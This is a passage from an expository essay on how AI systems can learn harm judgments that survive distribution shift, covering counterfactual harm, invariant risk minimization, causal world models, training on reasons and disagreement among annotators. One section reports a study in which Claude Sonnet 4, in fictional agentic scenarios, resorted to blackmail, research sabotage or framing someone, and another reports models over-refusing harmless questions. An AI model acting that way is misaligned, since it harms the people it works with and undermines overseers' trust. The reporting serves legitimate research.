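Theorems 3 and 4 assume that outcomes matter, meaning that each action's best outcome is better than every other action's worst. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated violates this assumption. The distribution shift may change the mechanism that produces the outcome, the noise in that mechanism, or both. The agent can retrain on unlimited data from the new environment, but it keeps the same objective.

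A simplified version of the proof compares two hospitals where a risky drug has an 80% survival rate. At North Hospital, the only patients allergic to the drug would have died anyway, so it harms nobody. At South Hospital, the only allergic patients would have recovered untreated, so it harms 20% of patients. A rival drug has the same survival rate and harms 10% of patients at both hospitals. The less harmful choice is therefore the risky drug at North and the rival drug at South. But each drug's survival rate is the same at both hospitals, so a score based on treatments and outcomes ranks the drugs the same way at both and must allow a needlessly harmful choice at one of them. Retraining the score at the other hospital would not help, because the data on treatments and outcomes would look the same.

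The theorem proves that a damaging shift exists, but not that such shifts are common. It also holds the score fixed. If doctors at South knew whom the allergy had killed and gave new feedback based on that, the score would change, and the theorem doesn't show that the new score would fail there.

The theorem is also a weaker objection to invariance than it may appear. North and South differ in the mechanism that produces the outcome, which invariance methods assume is the same everywhere. If that mechanism is the same, and the context records everything relevant that varies, then each drug's expected harm is the same everywhere. A developer could calculate that harm once and subtract it as a fixed penalty, and the resulting factual objective would be right at every hospital. So invariance can keep a correct harm judgment correct in new settings, but it can't produce that judgment from survival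 data.

The harm-averse agent has an advantage in this comparison because Theorem 2 assumes it knows the true structural causal model of each environment. North and South produce identical data, even from randomized trials, so no agent could learn from those data which hospital it was in. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the model is unrealistic in complex domains. Their theorems therefore show that avoiding harm robustly requires counterfactual knowledge, but not that a learning system can acquire it.

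### Estimating harm in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders. They used a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from several randomized trials, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in effect came with large proportional increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

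The 90% cut in expected harm is very small in absolute terms. Under the paper's formula and parameters, expected harm at the 19.3 mg dose is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The estimate also assumes that each patient has the same background noise with and without the drug, so that the noise cancels out of the comparison. The trials cannot confirm this, because a different assumption about how a patient's two possible outcomes are related would fit the data equally well and give a different figure for harm.

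When nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm that the data allow. For a choice between treating and not treating, with survival as the outcome, it is

$$P(\text{dies if treated, lives if not}) \le \min\{P(\text{lives if not treated}),\; P(\text{dies if treated})\}.$$

A randomized trial can measure both terms on the right. An agent that uses this limit in place of the true harm will never accept a worse ratio of harm to benefit than its $\lambda$ permits.

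The two drugs show how that guarantee can lead an agent to withhold a beneficial treatment. The limit is 0.2 for both drugs, because 20% of patients die on each, so an agent using it scores both at $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$. No treatment scores 0.5, so if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the agent leaves everyone untreated, even though the safe drug would save 30 more patients in every 100 without harming anyone. The dose study used $\lambda$ values of 10 and 100. To distinguish the drugs, the agent needs information beyond the survival data, such as pharmacological evidence that the safe drug can't kill.

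*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) objects to the whole approach because it depends on outcomes that nobody can observe together. The paper adds that recording more about each patient does not guarantee an exact answer. It favors "interventionist harm," a measure that uses only average outcomes under one action at a time, which trials can estimate. However, any such measure must score the safe and risky drugs the same.

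The paper also warns that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of patients do best on drug A, then B, then C, another third on B, then C, then A, and the rest on C, then A, then B. Two-thirds of patients do better on A than on B, two-thirds on B than on C, and two-thirds on C than on A. A rule that minimizes the number of people made worse off would keep switching. Richens and colleagues' measure avoids this particular cycle by adding up the sizes of losses instead of counting people. When two drugs are compared using each as the default for the other, the one with less expected harm always has the higher average utility, and a ranking by average utility can't contain a cycle.

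### What a robust agent has to know

Causal models are hard to learn, but Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must learn one to cope with enough different shifts. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The shifts are interventions on any variable in the environment, such as fixing its value or swapping its values around, and random mixtures of these interventions. If an agent has zero regret under all of them, an observer can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility from its decisions alone. If the regret is small, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

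The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. In forum A from the earlier example, half of comments are abusive and mentions of the identity group match abuse 80% of the time. Suppose an agent sees only whether a comment mentions the group and must remove abuse while keeping everything else. It then learns that an intervention has made a share $q$ of comments harmless, whatever they would otherwise have been. On this forum abuse causes mentions, so the intervention also makes mentions rarer, and the agent should keep removing comments that mention the group until $q$ reaches 60%. If mentions caused abuse instead, the intervention would leave them as common as before, and the agent should stop removing those comments when $q$ reaches 37.5%. An agent that always decides correctly therefore has to switch at 60%, which reveals that abuse causes mentions.

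Adapting to a shift in this way is more demanding than finding a rule that is stable under it. The insult rule is right 75% of the time on every forum and needs no information about what causes mentions. But on forum C, an agent that knew how mentions work there would be right 90% of the time, so the insult rule has a regret of 15 percentage points. Invariance methods incur that loss but don't require knowing what changed. Richens and Everitt's agent knows what changed and has to use that knowledge well without retraining. Their theorem also covers agents that aren't told what changed, because adapting without that information is harder.

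The theorem applies only to agents that are robust to interventions on every relevant variable, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to know less. It has exceptions for finely tuned environments, and it assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function. It also covers only decisions that do not themselves change the environment, such as labeling a comment, which excludes decisions like giving a patient a drug. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses such decisions. Less capable agents can manage with less knowledge. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead does not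 need to learn how its actions change the environment.

Even a perfect model of this kind might not be enough to judge harm. An observer can recover from the agent the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which is enough to predict the effect of any intervention. These probabilities are all the same at North and South hospitals. Richens and Everitt say that sufficiently capable agents must have a causal model that can support formal methods for avoiding harm. But for the two hospitals, their theorem guarantees only enough knowledge to calculate bounds on harm, and the bounds are the same at both.

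Knowing an action's consequences also doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid the bad ones. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model lets an agent pursue any goal defined on the same variables. An agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility with a negative $\lambda$ uses the same model to hurt people.

An outsider who wants to check what an agent expects faces a similar gap. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an agent's behavior reveals about the harm its internal model predicts. They assume the model correctly predicts each action's effects in the setting where the observer watches the agent. For the risky drug, the standard limits on such counterfactuals allow any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. (The inequality printed in the paper would give 0.3 to 0.5, which can't be right under the paper's own definition of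 harm, since only 20% of patients die on the drug.) Behavior reveals even less about counterfactual fairness, meaning whether a person would have fared differently as a member of another group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range of possible answers always has a width of 1. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that some variables will behave differently, but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision in the new environment.

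### From a causal model to a verdict

Even someone who knows the full causal model has to choose a default action, and that choice can change which option counts as more harmful. This table gives the expected harm of each option in the original example, measured against each default.

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: safe drug | Default: risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
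| Safe drug | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Risky drug | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the risky drug is the hospital's standard treatment and therefore the default, a harm-averse agent prefers it to the safe drug. The 0.16 is the proportion of patients who die on the safe drug but would have lived on the risky one.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, like the control group in a trial, and that people usually imply one when they ask about harm. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has not harmed him, because nobody expected her to. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives the risky drug, and the patient dies of the allergy, Richens and colleagues would compare the drug with no treatment, because the question is about what the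 drug did. These answers are sensible, but each relies on a person's understanding of the situation, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. A developer who wanted an agent to handle new settings on its own would have to supply such a method.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than that level and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation lets an analyst hold other events fixed as they actually happened.

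That feature helps when one threat preempts another. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost his property anyway, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did him no harm. The same question arises when a language model gives someone dangerous instructions that they could easily have found elsewhere. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version of their measure, which leaves out the effect of Alice's action on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain when to use this version. They also object that if the default is whatever is normal, a standard treatment that injures a patient counts as harmless.

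Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be the normal or morally preferable action, and that researchers who measure ordinary treatment effects also have to choose which causal paths to include. They then argue that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But an analyst who holds fixed that the first sniper never fired will conclude that a rescue would have succeeded, and that the officer harmed the soldier. A quantitative version of the rival definition compares an action with the best alternative for each person, so it implies that the safe drug is harmful because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on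 the risky one.

Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but they expect realistic models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues answer that even their dose study had too many possibilities to check, because doses and symptoms vary continuously.

This dispute does not weaken the claim that a causal model is necessary, since both sides need one, but it does show that a causal model is not sufficient. Two cases in Richens and colleagues' paper show this most clearly. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by someone she can't stop. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, yet the two causal models are identical except for their labels. Richens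 and colleagues conclude that the robbery calls for a measure of harm that ignores the effect on the other attacker, and the shooting for one that includes it. Someone has to choose the measure, the default, and what counts as better or worse for Bob. For a toxicity classifier, the annotators have already made all of these choices, and the classifier is trained only on their verdicts.

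## The case for ordinary training on broad data

Those verdicts may be enough if they come from sufficiently varied places. On this view, a system needs no invariance penalty because every spurious correlation fails somewhere in a large and varied body of data, and a model that relies on one makes errors that training corrects. This is the scaling hypothesis that Lopez-Paz tries to answer. He notes that the physicist Eugene Wigner accepted a version of it for science. Wigner wrote that even the laws of nature would matter less to someone with a complete description of every event they would ever encounter.

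### Adding the forum that breaks the pattern

In the forum example, the classifier trained on forums A and B failed on forum C because it relied on mentions of the identity group. Suppose we add C to the training data, so that each forum supplies a third of the comments. Mentions then match abuse only 60% of the time on average. In the logistic model, a mention is now worth 0.41 points instead of 1.73, while an insult is still worth 1.10, so the insult decides the result whenever the two disagree. The classifier now makes the same decisions as the insult rule and is right 75% of the time on every forum. Training it this way requires neither a penalty nor labels showing which forum each comment came from.

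The exceptions have to be common enough, though. If C supplies less than about 13% of the comments, the mention still outweighs the insult and the classifier still fails on C. Large networks can also fail by what Lopez-Paz describes as simplifying and memorizing. They learn a simple pattern that fits most examples, then memorize the rest. A network that sees mostly cows on grass and camels on sand can memorize its few training photographs of cows on beaches. It then has no training error but still misclassifies new photographs of cows on beaches.

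Training on broad data can also do better than an invariant rule. Nastl and Hardt found that, for predicting social outcomes, models using every available feature carried over better to new settings than models restricted to causal ones. In the forum example, a model that recognizes each forum from its text could treat mentions as a sign of abuse on A and B and as a sign of innocence on C. It would be right 87% of the time on average, using information that IRM is designed to discard. But on a fourth forum, the model would have to guess which of the first three the new forum resembled.

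### How much data each method needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two methods by sample complexity, the number of training examples that guarantees a good result. For ERM, a sufficient number is

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

With that many examples, the average error is within $\nu$ of the best achievable, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models and $L$ is the largest possible loss on one example. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, the corresponding number for IRM is

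$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of IRM penalty that the method tolerates and $L'$ limits how steeply the loss can change. With a large enough set of candidates, the first term is the larger one, and it differs from the ERM formula only in having a 4 instead of a 2. For a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, that means about 4% more data. Both methods converge to the same predictor, so the penalty gains nothing.

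The methods diverge when a spurious feature is an effect of the label, as mentions are an effect of abuse in the forum example. They also diverge when a hidden factor influences both, such as a news event that provokes abuse and also gets people talking about the group. Ahuja and colleagues prove for linear models that ERM then keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data. IRM gets within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant rule's coefficients, given

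$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. IRM also needs enough sufficiently different environments. If the label depends on $n$ inputs through a polynomial of degree $p$, the required number grows like $n^p$, so ten inputs and a quadratic relationship would call for something on the order of a hundred environments. Few collections of harm labels come from that many distinguishable sources.

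To test the theory, Ahuja and colleagues made three new versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, the label determines the color. In the confounded version, the random process that corrupts the labels also influences the color. The hybrid version combines these two mechanisms. In the covariate-shift version, nothing corrupts the labels, but the researchers kept mostly images whose color matched the label. This table gives the test-environment error for ERM and then IRM.

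| Version | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47% / 43% | 16% / 15% | 8% / 10% |
| Original (color is an effect of the label) | 78% / 77% | 75% / 60% | 72% / 33% |
| Confounded | 65% / 66% | 67% / 59% | 68% / 45% |
| Hybrid | 65% / 67% | 62% / 51% | 60% / 33% |

The first two rows contain the best evidence for and against ordinary training. Color matched the label equally often in both versions. But in the covariate-shift version, the digit's shape determines the label, so color adds nothing once a network can read shapes, which it learns to do better with more data. In the original, a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, and color helps predict which ones. Similarly, whether more data will stop a toxicity classifier from relying on mentions of identity groups depends on whether a comment's text determines how annotators label it.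 If it does, ordinary training should eventually be enough. If the label also depends on facts missing from the text, such as whether two users are friends, a mention may carry information about those facts, and ordinary training will keep using it.

IRM's wins in the table are less impressive than they look. On the confounded version, its 45% error is only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using only the training environments, but all four options were 10,000 or higher, so they could not have selected something close to ordinary training. ERM's permanent bias can also be too small to matter. In a regression experiment with a confounder, IRM outperformed ERM with little data but lost its advantage as the sample grew.

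The paper also continues the conversation between the two students whom Arjovsky and colleagues imagined. One suggests that the images in DomainBed, on which ordinary training does well, come close to covariate shift because people labeled them. She adds that invariance can't help when the features a network extracts from different environments don't overlap, as can happen when one environment contains photographs of birds and another contains sketches. When the features do overlap, she proposes training an ordinary model on each environment separately and checking whether the models disagree. If they disagree a lot, they are probably relying on spurious features.

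### Training on reasons

Language models learn from text, which contains explanations as well as examples. In a 2023 interview that Lopez-Paz quotes, Judea Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal or counterfactual questions. He had not allowed for the data being text in which people had already written down causal information. For example, the survival data from North and South hospitals are identical, but a case report could distinguish them by describing a patient who was recovering well until the drug caused a fatal allergic reaction.

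Moral explanations could help in a similar way. Explaining why a request is harmful excludes many mistaken rules that would fit the label alone. A model that has learned the reason might apply it to a case unlike any in its training data. Lopez-Paz adds that a model's own written reasoning can expose its reliance on a spurious feature, provided the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

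Developers have started to train models on the reasons behind desired behavior. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning the most harmful web pages in a training set into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains the harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026 because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

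Anthropic has tested the idea directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

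| Added training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same kind of data, increased to 85 million tokens | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

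The AI behaves well in every training example for the second and third rows, so the drop from 15% to 3% comes from other differences in its responses. The advice data are better evidence that reasons carry over to new cases, because in them a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. The last row is harder to interpret, because the rewriting step could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. In that step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants it to have.

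Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and can't rule out harmful behavior in others.

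Training on explanations of harm can also make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small language models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a stock refusal, an explanation of the harm, or both. They asked the models harmless questions containing alarming words. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of these after training on refusals with explanations, and 71% after training on the same explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

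The explanations helped little when a stock phrase came first. A model trained on refusals without explanations answered 48% of the harmless questions, more than the model trained on both the stock phrase and the explanations. Even starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the figure from 71% to 44%. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training requests containing the word "shoot." The share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. So a model can still learn a superficial pattern when its training data includes the reason for refusing.

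The form of the principles also matters. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two small models to reason about harmful requests, using either a detailed code of rules or a short principle with example cases. After training on the code, the models complied with 1.8% and 2.9% of harmful requests. After training on cases, both complied with 0.3%, a difference of only a few requests, and were also more helpful with harmless requests. When the researchers instead put the code in the prompt, they found that models focused on the listed kinds of harm and neglected others. This is how we would expect rules to fail when conditions change.

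*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models transfer between four collections of harmful images with captions. One model trained only on labels scored 91.6 out of 100 on new examples from its own collection but averaged 59.6 on the other three. The researchers then rewarded models for reaching the right verdict and for explaining how the picture and the words combined to cause harm. When the training data came from any one of three collections, this improved all 27 transfers to a different collection, by an average of 2.5 points. When it came from the fourth, whose labels are known to be inconsistent, seven of nine transfers got worse. Training a model to reason about bad labels may teach it to justify them. Saha and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in verdicts to the reward for correct answers rather than the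 reward for explanations.

Some guard models read a written policy each time they judge something, which lets users apply rules the model has never seen. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that training on varied policies helps with this, and that training on reasoning helps further. The gains don't always travel far:

- Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, report 89.3% accuracy on their own test set but 71.8% on the one built for *DynaGuard*.
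- In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data raised the score from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark that supplied them, but barely changed it on two others.
- *PolicyMem* (2026) left out one whole classification of harms at a time, and its AUC fell only from 0.958 to 0.930. Unsafe content in the missing classification still resembled what the remaining policies described.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that training on reasons generalizes better than training on labels alone, at least when the reasons are specific and the labels are sound. They are weaker evidence against invariance, because Kutasov, Kim, Jin, Saha and their colleagues compared different ways of training on reasons, rules and labels, but none of them tested an invariance penalty on the same data.

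### New environments and shared errors

Lopez-Paz's point that the world keeps producing new environments is a problem for the scaling hypothesis. He gives the example of a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly and then fails on four-digit ones. Training on more three-digit sums would not help, because many different procedures give the right answer to every three-digit sum.

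Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior is a real example. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but not once the models began acting as agents. The remedy was nonetheless broader and better training data. Even adding descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with more varied instructions, made safety training work faster. But Anthropic developed these remedies after it found the problem, and the scaling hypothesis doesn't imply that a developer will find the next problem before users do.

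More data also can't correct an error that runs through all of it. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its other training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced the misbehavior. More text with the usual mix of stories would presumably have reinforced it. Lopez-Paz says that asking one model the same question in many ways won't expose such errors, and recommends comparing different models, looking up outside sources or running experiments.

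Shared errors affect invariance methods just as much. These methods would keep the swearword detector in the earlier example because moderators everywhere delete swearing. Correcting such an error would require a different standard of harm from outside the data.

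## The case that harm has no fixed rule to learn

People may disagree about what that standard should be. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* argues that IRM does worse when the mechanism producing the label varies between environments. For a label such as "abusive," the mechanism is a person's judgment. If people in different settings judge the same words differently, harm labels undergo concept shift, and there is no single rule for any method to recover.

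### One slur in two communities

Some groups have reclaimed slurs that outsiders used against them, and their members now use the words with affection or pride. Suppose that in community R, which has reclaimed a certain slur, 20% of comments containing it are abusive. In community O, where most users are outsiders, the figure is 90%. Each community supplies 20,000 comments to a training set. In each, 1,000 comments contain the slur, and 2,000 are abusive, with or without the slur.

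A classifier whose only input is whether a comment contains the slur can't both use that input and be invariant, because the probability that a comment with the slur is abusive is 20% in R and 90% in O. In a logistic model, the best score for such a comment is −1.39 in R and 2.20 in O, so the predicted label also changes, from not abusive to abusive.

Ordinary training pools the data, in which 55% of comments with the slur are abusive, so it learns to flag every comment that contains it. IRM has to drop the slur, because any representation that keeps it has a different best classifier in each community. IRM is left with the overall rate of abuse, which is 10% in both communities, so it treats every comment as probably harmless. The table shows how often each rule is right about comments containing the slur.

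| Rule | Right in R | Right in O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every use (ordinary training) | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Ignore the slur (IRM) | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Use both slur and community | 80% | 90% | 85% |

IRM's rule is perfectly invariant, but it is less accurate on average than ordinary training and leaves up 900 abusive comments in O.

Adding the community's name as an input makes the classifier much more accurate. It also restores invariance, but only trivially, because the environment can't add information to features that already include it. Any other feature combined with the name would pass the invariance test for the same reason, including the mentions of an identity group that misled the classifier on forums A and B. The classifier also couldn't use the name of a third community to predict how people there use the slur, because the training data are compatible with any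 rate of abuse there, from 0% to 100%.

### Context that nobody recorded

The two communities may differ only in who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from posts by Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted LGBTQ+ slurs. Gender-queer annotators labeled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% of the same posts when they assumed the author did not.

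If those two rates held everywhere, there would be an invariant rule with the author's group as one of its inputs. A community whose members wrote 90% of the posts would have a harm rate of 22%, and a community of outsiders would have a rate of 82%. That difference is close to the gap between R and O, and it would arise even if both communities had the same standards. But a platform often can't know an author's group, and Dorn and colleagues note that some trans and non-binary people conceal their identity for safety.

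A model might infer the author's group from the text, but the five language models in the 2024 study were bad at this. They did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group. None scored above 0.24 on those posts by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Prompting the models to reason step by step about the author's identity helped little.

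Even knowing the author's group is not enough to settle whether a post is harmful. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts for each of three slurs and recruited annotators from the communities that have reclaimed those slurs. The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each post, first assuming the author belonged to their community, then assuming the author was an outsider. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.18 for authors from the community and 0.15 for outsiders. On the simpler question of whether the slur was derogatory, agreement was at most 0.33.

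Some of this disagreement came from missing information. One annotator thought a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. Interviews suggested that personal history mattered too. The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, recruited through groups for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim the results generalize.

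Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, tested how context affects toxicity labels. They took short posts about eight identity groups and had GPT-4o write a comment before each post and a reply after it. The added conversation changed many labels. Posts about Muslims, women and Black people tended to change from harmless to toxic, while posts about the other five groups tended to change from toxic to harmless. The share of posts labeled toxic was 40% both with and without context, so the overall rate hides these changes. Because the posts and conversations were synthetic, the size of the effect could be different on real forums.

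### Judges who disagree

A label also depends on who gives it. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 annotators in the United States and compared members of each targeted group with everyone else. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders usually saw more toxicity than members did, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members recognized. A developer therefore couldn't correct for outsiders' labels just by making the classifier more lenient.

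Toxicity ratings vary with annotators' beliefs as well as their identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to text in African American English and to vulgar language. It also found that Perspective API, a popular toxicity classifier, scored anti-Black text more like annotators with more racist beliefs than like other annotators. A classifier can be very consistent and still reflect the standards of annotators few platforms would choose.

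However, the measured effects of annotators' backgrounds are mostly small. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators further to the political right were more likely to label election-related posts as hate speech, but the strength of this association was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Who and What?* (2026) compared a hate speech dataset with an offensive language dataset and found no annotator characteristic that had a consistent effect across both.

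Some features of the text did stay predictive when the data changed, including negative sentiment and hateful or vulgar words. This is evidence for a shared rule, but the paper warns that models may also rely on mentions of particular groups, and a moderation system shouldn't flag every text about Muslims or Jews.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied requests to AI systems rather than social media posts. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues note that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts.

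These results weaken the claim that each demographic group has its own rule for harm, but they don't show that individuals share a rule. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study disagreed a great deal, but their age, politics and education didn't predict how they disagreed.

### Norms that vary by place and time

Differences between countries are easier to see. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), Chinese annotators labeled about 63% of a set of images with text as hate speech, while US annotators labeled 51%, so the two countries disagreed on at least 12% of the images. Any single rule misjudges each of those images by one country's standards, so its average error rate across the two countries is at least 6%.

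Some of the gap could come from the choice of annotators, since any two groups will disagree to some extent. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) tested this by comparing pairs of countries with pairs of randomly formed groups. Closely related countries agreed more than the random groups did, and culturally distant countries agreed significantly less. So a person's country helps predict which rule they apply, although people within a country are far from unanimous. In *Multi3Hate*, agreement within each of five countries was between 0.39 and 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

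Norms also change over time. Chance and colleagues describe how a slur for gay men was acceptable in American entertainment in the early 2000s, until advocacy led the public to reconsider it in the mid-2010s. Annotators in 2003 and 2018 might have labeled the same joke differently, and each group might have been right by the standards of its time. This account is historical, though, and the study did not measure how labels changed.

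### Moderation that changes what people write

Moderation can alter the data that later classifiers learn from. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For 100 posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author wasn't Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was. Perspective API scored all 100 posts at 0.40 or higher. The researchers connect this to reports from Black users that platforms suppress their posts and that they censor themselves to avoid this suppression.

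Self-censorship could make a biased filter seem accurate. In community R, 800 of the 1,000 comments containing the slur are harmless. If a strict filter led people to stop writing three-quarters of the harmless ones, 200 harmless and 200 abusive comments would remain. The share of these comments that are abusive would rise from 20% to 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind about any comment. A classifier trained on the new data would treat the slur as stronger evidence of abuse, which could deter more harmless uses.

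This process has the weakest evidence of the four. The users' reports are plausible, but Chance and colleagues did not measure how much people's writing changed.

### Choosing the environments

In the slur example, someone had already sorted the comments into R and O. Suppose a developer divided them by year instead, and each year contained equal numbers of slur comments from both communities. In every environment, 55% of the comments containing the slur would then be abusive. IRM would treat the slur as a stable sign of abuse and flag every use, as ordinary training does. So whether a relationship counts as invariant depends on how someone divided the data.

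The social sciences have had this problem for much longer than machine learning. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote in 2014 that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments in which to test a causal claim. Her reason was that deciding which population to study, and which subpopulations matter, is a major challenge of social research.

None of the obvious ways to divide data into environments works well for harm. Dividing by identity group assumes that a group's members share a standard, and Chance and colleagues found that they often don't. Treating every annotator as an environment avoids that assumption, but Lopez-Paz warns that looking for what too many environments have in common can turn up nothing. He also advises against using periods of time as environments in continual learning, because a method would then discard new patterns as unstable. A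 system that compared labels from 2003 and 2018 might ignore the slur for gay men, when it would do better to adopt the later judgment.

The choice is also partly moral. Requiring the same rule in R and O assumes that the two communities should have the same standard. Lopez-Paz observes that human operators mostly make such choices today, through the data they select and create. Later evidence can show that they chose badly on a question about birds or tumors, but it is less clear what evidence could show this for a question about offensive jokes.

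### Answers that preserve disagreement

Lopez-Paz thinks normative questions have no single objective core. For these questions, he recommends the procedure from Milli, Berker and colleagues' *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026). They argue that when someone asks what to do or think and there is no ground truth, the main danger is that a model will steer the person toward a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own.

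Their alternative, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), works in three steps:

1. The model chooses a population suited to the question, and the user may be able to change it.
2. It asks simulations of individual people from that population for their judgments.
3. It combines these into a response that also discloses whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

Such a system could report that a post containing the reclaimed slur would seem friendly to most people in R and abusive to most people in O. IRM would discard this difference.

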